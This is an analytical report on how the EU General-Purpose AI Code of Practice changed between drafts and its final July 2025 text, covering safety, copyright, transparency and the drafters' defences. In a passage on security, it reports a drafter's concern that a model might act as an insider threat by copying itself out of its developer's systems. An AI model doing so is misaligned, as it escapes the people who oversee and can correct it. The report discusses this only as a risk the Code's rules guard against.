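In the second draft, the drafters had described a disagreement among participants over whether outside testing should be mandatory or voluntary. Providers pointed out that there were still few qualified assessors and feared that mandatory testing would turn into a system of prior approval. The drafters replied at the time that companies could reject an assessor's recommendations, and they relied on the recital of the AI Act that mentions outside testing as an alternative to internal testing.

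The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the change because companies would find it harder to exempt themselves. The think tank interface called outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process and defended it despite "mounting opposition" from industry. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, technology industry bodies considered the assessments "burdensome".

The drafters expanded third-party testing a few weeks after Google's Kent Walker attacked it in February, which is the best evidence that they were not simply giving in to pressure.

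### Smaller companies

The second draft gave small and medium-sized companies much of their relief through the KPIs, which often set them a target of zero or did not apply to them. When the drafters removed the KPIs, they had to put that relief elsewhere.

In the safety part of the third draft, smaller companies did not have to share their evaluation tools with others and had five fewer items to document for each model. If they could not meet the scientific standards for evaluations, they could agree on an alternative with the AI Office. The drafters justified such exceptions by proportionality, which the AI Act requires. On this point they did not follow the large companies, whose trade group CCIA Europe had opposed different rules for smaller companies.

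However, smaller companies lost a useful exemption in the copyright part. In the December draft, only larger companies had to let rightsholders lodge complaints. In March, the drafters extended this duty to every signatory and added only a general statement that compliance should be proportionate to a company's size. This change may well have affected more firms than all the relief in the safety part, because very few small companies have models with systemic risk, while the copyright rules covered all providers.

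The rules on whistleblowers also changed. The second draft listed the main duties of companies with more than 50 employees under the EU's whistleblowing directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days. The third draft replaced this with a much shorter promise, with no minimum number of employees, not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the protections had "seemingly" been stripped back, though the directive still bound larger companies whatever the Code contained.

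### Copyright

Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, who handled copyright, reduced the number of measures from eleven to six. They wrote that they had kept the core elements "in a simplified and clearer form". They kept the duty to obey robots.txt but changed the substance of several other measures.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Company's copyright policy | Publish a summary | Publishing a summary is encouraged |
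| Datasets obtained from others | Seek assurances about copyright and lawful access, and examine samples if these are insufficient | Make reasonable efforts to find out whether web crawlers obeyed robots.txt |
| Access to protected works | Make reasonable efforts to ensure that access is lawful | Do not circumvent barriers such as paywalls |
| Piracy websites | Take reasonable measures to exclude widely known sites | Make reasonable efforts to exclude sites identified by European courts or authorities |
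| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | Make best efforts to respect them, in line with widely used industry standards | Make best efforts, but only for methods agreed across industries or through talks at EU level |
| Output that copies protected works | Make best efforts to prevent the training fault that causes it | Make reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that leads to repeated infringement |
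| Complaints from rightsholders | About the use of their works in training | About breaches of the Code's copyright commitments |

Not every change favoured the companies. The promise not to circumvent paywalls was firmer than a promise to make reasonable efforts, although it did not cover works posted on open websites without permission. An official list of piracy sites would also have been easier to apply than the phrase "widely known".

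The third draft weakened the measure on datasets the most. A company that obtained a collection of pirated books from someone else would no longer have had to ask about their copyright status. It would only have had to ask whether any crawler involved had followed robots.txt, which is irrelevant if the books came from a pirate library. Copyright law would still have applied to the company, but the Code would have done little to expose the problem.

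Industry asked for "reasonable efforts" on datasets and opt-outs, but that request explains less of the third draft's wording than it seems to. The second draft already used almost the same phrase for datasets and lawful access. For opt-outs, the drafters kept the stricter "best efforts" and narrowed the range of methods instead. The clearest weakening from "best" to "reasonable" was in the measure on output.

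In late March, a coalition of organisations representing authors, performers and other rightsholders rejected the draft in a joint statement. They argued that the draft misinterpreted EU copyright law and undermined the AI Act, and that having no code would be better. This position makes sense even though they wanted strict rules, because Article 53 would still have required every provider to have a copyright policy, and rightsholders could have argued for a demanding interpretation. A weak code approved by the AI Office might have become the accepted standard.

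### Industry's complaints

According to Slaughter and May, industry bodies were also unhappy with the copyright measures and said that "serious issues remain". But the third draft was less favourable to rightsholders than the December draft on most of the disputed points, so complaints from both sides do not mean that the drafters had reached a balanced position.

The industry paper *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* called parts of the draft overly complex and beyond the AI Act, but it also welcomed "several improvements", including a transparency section closer to the law. In that section, the drafters had provided a single form for documenting a model and specified that the authorities could request only the items strictly necessary for their work.

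The paper's more practical objection was that some provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clearly making anyone safer. The drafters had accepted much the same argument when they cut the six-monthly reviews, but it is harder to apply to outside evaluation, because a company's own testers may share its blind spots. The companies also warned that the "ecosystem" was not ready for some measures. A shortage of qualified assessors would have been a good reason for a later start, which the drafters had already granted, but a weaker reason for making the assessments voluntary.

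## What changed between the third draft and the final text

The drafters published no version of the Code between the third draft of 11 March 2025 and the final text of 10 July. The final text has no explanatory notes like those in the March draft, so comparing the two versions is the best way to find out what the drafters gave up and what they kept. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the drafters, reproduces all three chapters of the final text.

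The comparison doesn't fully support anyone's complaints from July. The drafters dropped one copyright duty and turned a promise to protect whistleblowers into an example. But they brought back six-monthly reports, which they had removed in March, and replaced most of the soft wording on copyright with firm promises.

### From sixteen safety commitments to ten

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), the nine drafters responsible for the Safety and Security chapter, reduced its commitments from sixteen to ten in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The content shrank less than the number of commitments because they merged several duties into other commitments. The duties to assess risks during development and to review the safety framework became part of the commitment on the framework. The duties to send documents to the AI Office went into the commitments on those documents.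 Documentation and publication now share one commitment.

The final text also dropped the separate commitment on outside evaluation and moved most of its content to an appendix. The content is still as binding as before, since a measure in the main text requires companies to test their models as the appendix describes. The promise not to retaliate against whistleblowers became weaker, because the final text includes it in a list of examples.

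### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In both versions, each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the Code regulates only how the company makes and justifies that decision. The drafters loosened some of these rules and tightened others.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required a company to define levels of risk for each of the four compulsory risks, including at least one "unacceptable systemic risk tier". The final text instead requires "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". For cyberattacks, the March draft would have made a company state how much hacking ability it considered unacceptable, at least without better safeguards. The July text lets it define a level just above what its current model can do, then a higher one when the next model reaches that level. The company no longer has to name a limit in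 advance, but it still has to explain why its levels keep the risk acceptable and what safeguards each level would require.

The drafters also dropped a requirement that a company's criteria "align with best practices" endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with AI Office guidance where available. They also removed a rule in the March glossary that would have barred companies from calling an evaluation method state of the art if the AI Office had listed it as insufficient. Under an introductory clause, companies are still asked to read the chapter in line with the office's guidance.

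Other changes made the rules stricter. Under the third draft, published in March, companies would use their risk assessment to "inform the decision of whether or not to proceed" with a model. Under the final text, published in July, they "will only proceed" if they have found the risks acceptable. They must also judge the model's overall risk, whereas the third draft dealt with each risk separately. A model with several risks just below the limit might pass each test and still be too dangerous as a whole.

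The final text also does more about risks outside the compulsory list, such as discrimination, which the drafters did not put back on that list. Under the March draft, a company had to consider such a risk only if it could reasonably foresee it. Now every company must first list possible risks of five types, one of which is risks to fundamental rights, and then work out which are systemic. It must also define levels for each systemic risk it finds, except for non-compulsory risks that levels don't suit.

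The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, criticised the final text in July for leaving too much to providers' discretion. Providers do set their own risk thresholds, and they are the first to interpret the word "appropriate", which appears throughout the chapter. But the glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", so the AI Office can challenge a measure that is merely convenient. Most of this discretion was already in the third draft. The real loss since March is the requirement that providers name an unacceptable level of risk beforehand, because the AI Office could later have held them to that level.

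### When a company needs outside evaluators

The final text still requires outside testing before release. The drafters removed the grace period that would have run until 2 November 2025. Their example of a serious search for an evaluator is now a public call lasting 20 business days, up from two weeks. The rule for companies that find no evaluator stayed much the same.

However, the final text gives outsiders less to do. The third draft called for "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". The final text only requires outsiders to "conduct model evaluations", which means testing what the model can do. They don't have to examine the rest of the company's reasoning, such as its estimate of how likely misuse is.

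The exemption for models that are about as safe as an existing one also became wider:

- A company may compare its model with any model released before the Code's publication in July. The March cut-off was 2 May.
- It may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk. In March, the new model's scores all had to be equal or lower.
- It can claim the exemption for one risk at a time. In March, the whole model had to qualify.

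The last change could save companies a lot of work. Suppose a new model is better at chemistry than its predecessor but no better at manipulating people. The third draft would have required outside evaluators to assess every systemic risk the company had identified, while the final text may only require them to assess the risk from chemical weapons. This seems a reasonable use of scarce evaluators, provided the company is right that the model is no better at manipulation.

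The drafters added two safeguards against mistakes. The company must allow a margin for uncertainty when it compares the models. If the older model later turns out not to be safe enough to serve as a reference, the company has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

The final text still requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. That access now includes the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal problems that don't show in the answer. But models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this duty too, and companies can delay publication of the evaluators' findings for 30 business days instead of 30 calendar days.

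### When the AI Office receives the report

In the Model Report, a company tells the AI Office how it assessed a model and why it considers the model safe enough. Under the third draft, companies would have had to submit the report "at the latest by the time" they released the model. The final text keeps this deadline but lets companies delay the report "by up to 15 business days", or three weeks.

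The delay is allowed only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly provides an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, but it can leave out the detailed evaluation results and the description of the safeguards.

Pour Demain, the think tank where Farrell works, objected to reports that arrive after release, which the final text allows. But the March rule would not have given the AI Office time to study a report before release either, because a company could have sent it on release day. Neither version required the office's approval for release.

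The final text also dropped a requirement that drew less notice but was probably a bigger loss for the AI Office. Under the third draft, once a company notified the office that a new model had crossed or would cross the threshold for systemic risk, it would have had four weeks to send an early assessment of the model. The assessment would have contained forecasts of the model's abilities, the risks identified so far and the plans for dealing with them. In some cases, the company would have had to update it during development. The office could have used these documents to ask questions months before release.

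The final text has no such early assessment. The office does receive the company's general safety framework, which the company must finalise at least two weeks before release and then hand over within five business days. The framework includes estimates of when the company will develop models that exceed its current highest level of risk. Each Model Report must also outline the company's plans for the model over the following six months. But these documents contain little about a particular model still in training.

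The drafters made the rules that apply after a model's release much stricter. The final text brings back a fixed interval, with an updated report due "at least every six months" for each company's most capable models. A company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the company will replace it with a more capable one within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

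The drafters also restored a backward-looking check that they had dropped in March. A company's annual review of its framework must again cover any times the company failed to follow it, and why. In the third draft, the review mainly covered whether the company was likely to follow the framework over the next twelve months. Model Reports must now include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples let the office see for itself what the model did.

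### What companies must publish

Five members of the European Parliament complained in July about last-minute removals from the Code. The publication rules are a good test of this complaint because they became weaker in each version.

In the second draft, companies had to publish their frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive passages removed. In March, the drafters limited this to cases "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation of systemic risks", saying they wanted to follow the AI Act more closely. The final text has much the same condition, "if and insofar as necessary", so the most important restriction was public four months before the Code was finished.

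The final text requires companies to publish less than the third draft did. Under that draft, released in March, a company that had to publish could have met the duty with its full framework and a summary of each Model Report, including its reasons for releasing the model. Under the final text, a summary of the framework is enough, and the summary of a Model Report needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The company no longer has to publish its reasons for the release, and it doesn't have to publish anything about a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

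Outsiders therefore lost more than the AI Office did, since the office still gets the full report. But the office may notice fewer mistakes as a result, because independent researchers can't criticise a company's reasoning if they can't read it.

The lawmakers were right that the drafters had removed material since the last public draft. The published texts are not enough to confirm that this happened at the last minute, because the drafters could have made a change at any time after March and it would still have first appeared on 10 July.

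### Protection for whistleblowers

The third draft contained a separate commitment "to not retaliating against any worker providing information about systemic risks" to the authorities. It also required companies to tell their workers every year about any AI Office mailbox for such information.

The final text describes retaliation in more detail. It mentions dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment, and it covers "any person" with work-related information. These details appear only among "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture". A company has to promote such a culture, and retaliation would be evidence that it had failed, but the company makes no explicit promise never to retaliate.

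The EU's whistleblowing directive, which the drafters refer to in the chapter's introductory clauses, still limits the damage. In March, however, they had noted the concern that it did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees, and had written the commitment partly to close that gap. Few companies that small have models with systemic risk, but a small AI laboratory with one very capable model is conceivable.

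In a statement published with the final text, the nine safety drafters listed whistleblower protection among the remaining "legal gaps" and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel where people could make AI-related disclosures anonymously.

### Security and its new exemption

Under the third draft, published in March, companies would have promised to protect unreleased models to at least "the RAND SL3 security goal", the think tank's level for stopping well-resourced criminals. Under the final text, published in July, each company promises to define its own "Security Goal". The change is a smaller concession than it looks, because the goal must cover certain attackers, including outside groups not backed by a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack.

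Measures such as background checks and encrypted storage became more binding. The third draft listed them as examples, while the final text makes them the default. A company that departs from one must achieve the same objective in another way and justify this in its Model Report.

The drafters narrowed the scope of the security measures. The third draft protected a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and also "associated assets", such as training code and unpublished insights into algorithms, which could help a thief build a similar model. The final measures concentrate on the parameters.

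The drafters also added an exemption from all of the security rules for any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. More older models will qualify as downloadable models improve.

Besides theft, the same commitment covers sabotage by insiders and the protection of physical infrastructure, which remain just as important when someone else has released a better model. A model that is weaker overall might also be stronger at one dangerous task. The cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exemption, so a company that relies on the exemption will still have to work out what the law requires.

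### Serious incidents

The deadlines for a first report after a serious incident still range from two to fifteen days, but the drafters changed which incidents fall under each deadline. The March draft gave companies ten days to report "grave harm to a person's physical integrity". The July text applies the ten-day limit to "a death of a person" and moves serious injuries to the fifteen-day limit. The drafters also deleted the word "immediately", which had come before each deadline.

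Other changes made the requirements stricter. A company must now report an incident if it has established, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model contributed to it. The third draft had spelled out such a lower threshold for only some types of harm. Serious harm to mental health now counts explicitly. Companies must keep their records for at least five years, up from 36 months.

The final Code still covers near misses, in which a serious incident almost happened. The third draft required a company reporting an incident to include "any known near-misses" of a similar kind that preceded it. The final text requires the company to report patterns connected to the incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". A near miss can now be a reason to update the Model Report, even if no serious incident follows.

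Several smaller changes in the safety chapter show the same mixture:

| Subject | Third draft | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluations | Results good enough for a major machine learning conference or leading journal | High scientific rigour, without this comparison | Weaker |
| Evaluation tools | Larger companies share them with others | Sharing appears only among the introductory principles | Weaker |
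| Gradual release | Best efforts to release models in stages | One example of a possible safeguard | Weaker |
| Time for evaluators | 20 business days could indicate that they had enough | At least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases | Slightly stronger |
| Responsibility inside the company | Following certain international standards is enough | The company must meet a list of conditions to be presumed compliant | Stronger |
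| Keeping safety documents | At least 12 months after the model's retirement | At least 10 years after its release | Stronger in most cases |
| Relief for smaller companies | Small and medium-sized companies | Also somewhat larger companies, known as small mid-caps | Weaker |

### The datasets that disappeared from the Code

AI companies collect some of their training data themselves, but they also use datasets that other companies, researchers or volunteers have compiled, often by copying large parts of the web. The duty covering these datasets is the clearest example of one that the drafters narrowed with each version and then removed.

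A company might download a large collection of news articles from a research group whose crawler ignored robots.txt. The collection would then include articles from publishers that had asked crawlers to stay away.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required the company to seek assurances about copyright and lawful access and, if the answers were insufficient, to examine samples. The company would probably have found the publishers' articles, or at least learned that the group could not say how it had obtained them.

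Under the third draft, a company using data that another group had crawled would have had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about whether the crawler had followed robots.txt. Checking the group's website or emailing the group could have been enough. The drafters stated that the company did not have to check the data work by work. The measure did not specify what the company should do if it learned that the crawler had ignored robots.txt.

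The final text dropped the third draft's measure on asking about ready-made datasets, which cut the number of copyright measures from six to five. Under the final Code, a signatory that crawls the web itself, or pays someone to do so, must obey robots.txt, respect paywalls and avoid known piracy sites. If it acquires a ready-made dataset containing the same articles instead, the Code doesn't require it to ask anything about that dataset.

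The final text still mentions content collected by third parties in one new sentence, in the measure on opt-outs. It states that the commitment "does not affect the application of Union law" to such content. So the company may still be breaking copyright law when it trains its model on the articles. But the publishers are less likely to find out, and the complaints procedure won't help them much, because it covers only breaches of the Code's own copyright commitments.

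The deletion is also hard to reconcile with Article 53 of the AI Act, which does not distinguish between data a company collects and data it obtains from others. A company can follow all five measures and still have no procedure for one of its main sources of data. But the company has made a general promise to have a policy that complies with copyright law, and the AI Office could ask how that policy deals with datasets.

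### Firmer promises on copyright

Most of the remaining measures became more favorable to rightsholders. The word "efforts", which had softened several promises in the March draft, no longer appears in any of them.

| Subject | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Piracy sites identified by authorities | "make reasonable efforts to exclude" them | "to exclude" them |
| Opt-outs other than robots.txt | "make best efforts to identify and comply with" them | "to identify and comply with" them |
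| Output that copies protected works | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk" of memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent" infringing copies |
| Information about crawlers | "reasonable measures", for example publication | Publication and a way to receive automatic updates |
| Complaints | The company may reject unfounded or excessive ones | The company must act on others diligently and "within a reasonable time" |

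These changes matter because it is hard to prove that a company has not made a reasonable effort. A company whose crawler copies a site on an official piracy list has broken the July promise, but under the March wording it could have argued that it had tried. The drafters also removed a condition that a piracy site must have no substantial legitimate uses.

The change to the measure on infringing output may be the most valuable to authors. Under the March draft, companies promised only to reduce the risk that a model would repeatedly produce infringing copies. The final measure applies even if a model produces such a copy only once. It also concerns what the model produces, which an author can observe. It is much harder to establish from outside whether the model has memorised a book.

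The new, firm promise to respect opt-outs covers only methods that a standards organisation has adopted, or that are widely used, technically workable and generally agreed in talks at EU level. It does little for photographers until such a method exists for photographs. The drafters also qualified the duty to follow future versions of robots.txt. It applies only if the body that maintains the protocol has shown that AI companies and rightsholders can implement them.

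The transparency chapter changed much less. Companies may now choose whether to use the documentation form from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as long as they record the same information. When firms that build on a model request further necessary information, the provider must normally answer within 14 days, whereas the third draft only required it to act in a timely manner. Companies must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. The third draft counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal.

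CCIA Europe, the technology lobby group, still found the final Code too burdensome. The text partly supports this for the companies with the most capable models. They have to pay for outside evaluation or search for an evaluator, update their reports every six months and keep documents for a decade. Some of these burdens are heavier than in the March draft. But the safety drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow their chapter. Every other signatory has only the commitments on documentation and copyright. CCIA Europe's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that its members got whatever they wanted.

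### Which changes were concessions

A change is a concession if companies wanted it and the drafters would not have made it otherwise. Part of the first condition is fairly easy to check because one detailed industry response to the third draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, is public. The response has no named author, so its requests cannot be attributed to a particular company.

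*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* makes nine recommendations on the safety rules. The drafters clearly followed two of them, removing the early assessment of new models and deleting a suggestion to test multilingual models in all major European languages. They partly followed three others by shortening the chapter, making the qualifications for evaluators indicative, and giving companies more choice in how to monitor models after release.

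The drafters rejected the remaining four proposals. Outside evaluation remained compulsory. Harmful manipulation stayed on the list of risks that companies must assess, although the paper argued that it depends too much on how other firms use a model. Companies must still test a model in the context where people are likely to use it. The rules on incidents still cover near misses, although with softer wording.

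This is a modest success rate for a group with so much leverage, but some recommendations mattered more than others. Removing the early assessment helped companies a lot, because they would otherwise have had to disclose plans for unfinished models.

This change is also the most likely to have been a concession. The paper asked the drafters to delete the measure and move suitable parts of it into the framework and the Model Report, and the final text closely resembles that request. The paper argued that an assessment before the end of training would be premature and misleading. This is a fair point about evaluation results, but less so about plans and forecasts, which are useful because they come early. However, the drafters had already announced in March that they expected to streamline this commitment further, so they may have been looking for something to cut before the paper reached them.

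For the other main changes, the table compares this paper with other possible reasons.

| Change | Did the paper ask for it? | Another possible reason | Was it a concession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unacceptable risk level named in advance | No | The AI Act sets no such level | Unclear |
| Outside evaluation stays mandatory, with wider exemptions | It wanted evaluation to be voluntary | Qualified evaluators are scarce | The exemptions may be, the duty is not |
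| Model Report up to three weeks late | No | The AI Act does not require approval before release | Unclear |
| Less publication | No | Article 55 contains no duty to publish | Unclear |
| Whistleblower promise becomes an example | No | A separate directive covers most workers | Unclear |
| Security exemption for weaker models | No | Protection only has to be "adequate" | Unclear |
| Six-monthly reports return | No | Companies must keep reducing risks after release | No |
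| Dataset duty dropped | No | The AI Act gives no obvious reason | Probably, but not certainly |
| Firmer promises on copyright | No | The AI Act requires a policy that complies with copyright law | No |

The six-monthly reports and the firmer promises on copyright are the two changes that clearly went against industry, which had asked for the opposite on both. The drafters also kept compulsory outside assessment, despite industry's objections. They would hardly have made these choices if they had only been trying to collect signatures.

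The dataset duty is harder to judge. The industry paper on the third draft contained no request to delete it. But an earlier industry paper, on the second draft, included an objection to checks on the copyright status of such datasets, so companies got what they had asked for, in two steps.

The drafters may have made this change to protect rightsholders, not because of pressure from companies. By March, the measure had become so weak that rightsholders might have been better off without it, because a company could have asked whether a crawler followed robots.txt and then presented the answer as proof that it had done enough. The new sentence about third-party content, which specifically mentions opt-outs, is consistent with that aim. But the drafters could also have solved the problem by strengthening the measure, as they did with most of the others. Companies benefited most from their decision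 not to do so.

Legal caution is a plausible reason for the weaker rules on publication and whistleblowers. Article 55 mentions neither, and in March the drafters had described their ban on retaliation as a "modest" requirement derived from the general duty to reduce risks. Their request for a new reporting channel suggests that they still considered the subject important in July. They may have moved the promise because they doubted its legal basis or because a company or an official objected to it, and the published text fits both explanations equally well.

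The lack of a written request is weak evidence that nobody asked. A provider that wanted three more weeks for its Model Report could have asked for them at a workshop or in the June talks with officials.

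## How the drafters defended their text

The drafters know which of these changes companies asked for, but in public they explained what the Code required much more often than how they had decided on it. The statements they made jointly are more cautious than those they made under their own names, because everyone who signed them had to accept every sentence.

### The statements on the drafts

All thirteen drafters signed the opening statement of each public draft. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they gave participants two weeks to comment. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they promised further improvements. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they conceded that the text lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. By admitting faults, they made the drafts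 harder to attack for them, but any company that read the statements also knew that every measure was still open to change.

The drafters thanked participants for feedback that had led to "substantial changes". In their notes in the safety part, they sometimes mentioned who had asked for a change, but they did not do so in the opening statements, so a reader could not tell whether a change was a correction or a concession.

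With the third draft, the drafters directed readers to the website that Zacherl ran. It has the text, two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer, in which the drafters of the relevant parts answer common questions from participants. The European Commission also announced an executive summary. For an organisation with one person following the whole process, the site was probably more useful than the opening statements.

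### The statements on the final text

The final text came out in three separately authored chapters, and each chapter's drafters introduced it in their own way. In a short note to the Transparency chapter, Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani reminded companies that authorities must give the legal basis and purpose of any request for documents and must keep trade secrets confidential. This answered a complaint that Google and the US administration had both made, although the protection came from the AI Act, not the drafters.

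On 10 July 2025, the nine safety drafters published a longer statement, which also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and faced "challenging legal constraints", but did not describe any of them.

Most of the statement consists of demands on the Commission. The nine wanted regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* put that demand first. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the law to grow to 200. They attributed the figure of 100 to "a group of AI experts", probably the signatories of the 25 June letter that had warned the Commission against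 industry pressure. They held up the UK's AI Security Institute as a model because it approaches candidates directly and pays technical staff much more than governments usually do. They worried that the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following the latest AI research.

The drafters wrote most sharply about the number of companies their chapter would cover. They said they had "clearly and repeatedly" told the AI Office that they were drafting for 5 to 15 providers. But by the estimates they cited, hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to let companies quickly contest the presumption it creates, or to use criteria other than computation. The Commission had evidently not satisfied them by the day the Code came out.

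### Individual drafters

Yoshua Bengio was the first to speak about pressure. On 14 February, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models* that Bengio expected a lot of it as the Code neared its final form, amid political pressure "to dilute or even eliminate the AI Act". Bengio said the Code should create a level playing field among providers and encourage innovation in AI safety. He also rejected some of the criticism of the second draft, which Meta and Google had attacked earlier that month.

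In his talk *EU CoP's Security Focus*, Bengio also explained to security specialists why the drafters wanted companies to meet the third of the security levels defined by the think tank RAND. He said that people might steal a model to run it without safeguards, and that a model might act as an "insider threat" by copying itself out of the company's systems. He called the third level "a good compromise" because the fourth and fifth would require new research, which he thought governments should pay for. The audience laughed when he mentioned "some pushback". He probably gave the talk before July, because the final text no longer names the third level.

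This is a reasonable argument about what companies could do at the time, but it does not show that the third level was high enough. Bengio told the same audience that the models to worry about were those of the next one to three years, which would be much more capable. The final text kept his point about insider threats and includes measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems.

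In the week the Code appeared, Markus Anderljung explained that companies need external evaluators if a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market" (Transformer, *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, 2025). This is a good summary of the rule, though a company can compare its new model only with one it knows well, usually its own. The company also makes the first judgement about whether its model is riskier, so Anderljung's explanation does not settle The Future Society's complaint about providers' discretion.

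Matthias Samwald said in a statement from his university dated 8 August (MedUni Vienna, 2025) that people expected the rules to form the basis for international agreements and best practices. He added that the rules created a foundation of trust, which he wanted to use to "massively accelerate" safe AI development in Europe. The university wrongly described the Code as "binding guidelines"; companies choose whether to sign it.

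In autumn 2025, Bengio and Bommasani discussed the Code at an event in San Francisco with an AI Office specialist and two industry representatives. *Brussels to the Bay*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the topics, which included California's new AI safety law, SB 53, and the Code's possible effects outside Europe. It does not attribute an opinion to either drafter. Their participation shows at least that both were willing to present the Code at a Commission-backed event after their work on it had ended.

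Bengio spoke about the Code again at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) contains a reply to his speech by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. According to Benifei, Bengio said the Code came from a "co-legislative process" involving civil society, companies and academics, and ended by asking for enough resources for the AI Office. The term "co-legislative", which may have been Benifei's own, is misleading because the participants had no vote.

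The joint texts are the most reliable evidence of what Marietje Schaake, Céline Castets-Renard, Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Anka Reuel thought of the Code.

### The arguments and the objections to them

#### Fidelity to the AI Act

The drafters wrote in March that the provisions of the AI Act had "principally guided" them. This was their answer both to companies, which thought the Code went beyond the law, and to lawmakers and campaigners, who thought it fell short.

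CDT (2025) and other civil society organisations raised a more difficult objection in a joint letter on the third draft. They warned that a provider could argue that it did not have to tell firms building on its model about an optional risk it had not selected. They also thought this made the Code a poor basis for a later technical standard.

The drafters answered in the preamble to the same draft that the law still requires a provider to assess and reduce a risk even if the Code has no measure on it. This is correct, but the Commission promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, so a risk the Code did not cover was likely to get less attention.

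In July, the nine safety drafters gave a better reason, arguing that the law's duties on systemic risk apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. But they used this argument to keep the number of companies covered small, not to explain why assessing the risk of discrimination had become optional. The lawmakers who had complained in March did not get that explanation from the joint statement.

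Alexander Peukert and Castets-Renard wrote in the final copyright chapter that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law, which only the courts can interpret. They were responding directly to rightsholders, who had accused the drafters of misinterpreting that law. A court applying copyright law is therefore free to ignore the Code. Rightsholders could still reasonably worry that the AI Office would check little beyond compliance with the Code.

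#### Proportionality

The drafters required each measure to be suitable for its purpose, necessary for it, and not excessively burdensome. They never published the results of this test for individual measures, so nobody can check how they weighed the burden of outside evaluation, for example, against its benefit.

The nine drafters' main reply to complaints about burden was that only a few large companies would have to follow the safety chapter. This reply is convincing only as long as few companies pass the threshold, and the drafters themselves warned that more might soon do so.

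The reply also misses part of what smaller companies wanted. In its March 2025 comments on the third draft, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, criticised two of the compulsory risk categories and was concerned that the draft had reduced transparency overall, to the disadvantage of smaller actors. A small firm that depended on a large provider's model could lose information when the drafters reduced that provider's paperwork.

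#### A level playing field

Bengio bases his argument for common rules on competition. A company that spends months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, so companies may be more careful if their rivals have to be careful too. The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point at the 2026 summit in India, saying that the heads of leading AI companies claimed they would like to take more safety steps but felt unable to because of competitive and geopolitical pressure.

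The Code only partly evens out competition between its signatories. Each signatory sets its own limit for acceptable risk, so a cautious company can still lose out to one that accepts more risk and has filled in all the same reports.

The AI Act still applies to Meta, so the company's refusal to sign the code weakens the argument less than it might seem to. The bigger gap is that companies can release models outside Europe without following the Act.

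#### Existing company practice

The drafters wrote that industry best practice had informed the third draft. If companies already followed many of the practices in the Code, they could hardly call it "technically unfeasible", as Meta's Joel Kaplan had called the second draft.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a report published through an Oxford AI governance initiative, compares the third draft's safety measures with the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The researchers collected passages relevant to individual measures from the companies' safety frameworks and the documents they publish with their models.

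Such passages are good evidence that a measure is feasible for at least one company. They are weaker evidence that the company does what it wrote, and they do not show that its competitors could do the same at a reasonable cost. The argument is also awkward for the drafters, because the closer the Code is to what companies already do, the less it changes their behaviour. Its main benefit may be making it harder for companies to drop voluntary promises later, since the AI Office can ask a signatory why it has stopped keeping them.

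#### International influence

Samwald and the other safety drafters presented their chapter as a starting point for global standards. In August 2025, Chatham House wrote that the EU's rules offered important lessons for other countries, but noted that many governments were moving away from strict AI regulation.

California's SB 53 is the best early example for the drafters. Transformer described the bill's July version as an even lighter version of the Code, because it would make large developers publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents. The resemblance doesn't prove that the Code influenced the bill, since both could have drawn on the safety frameworks that companies were publishing before either text existed.

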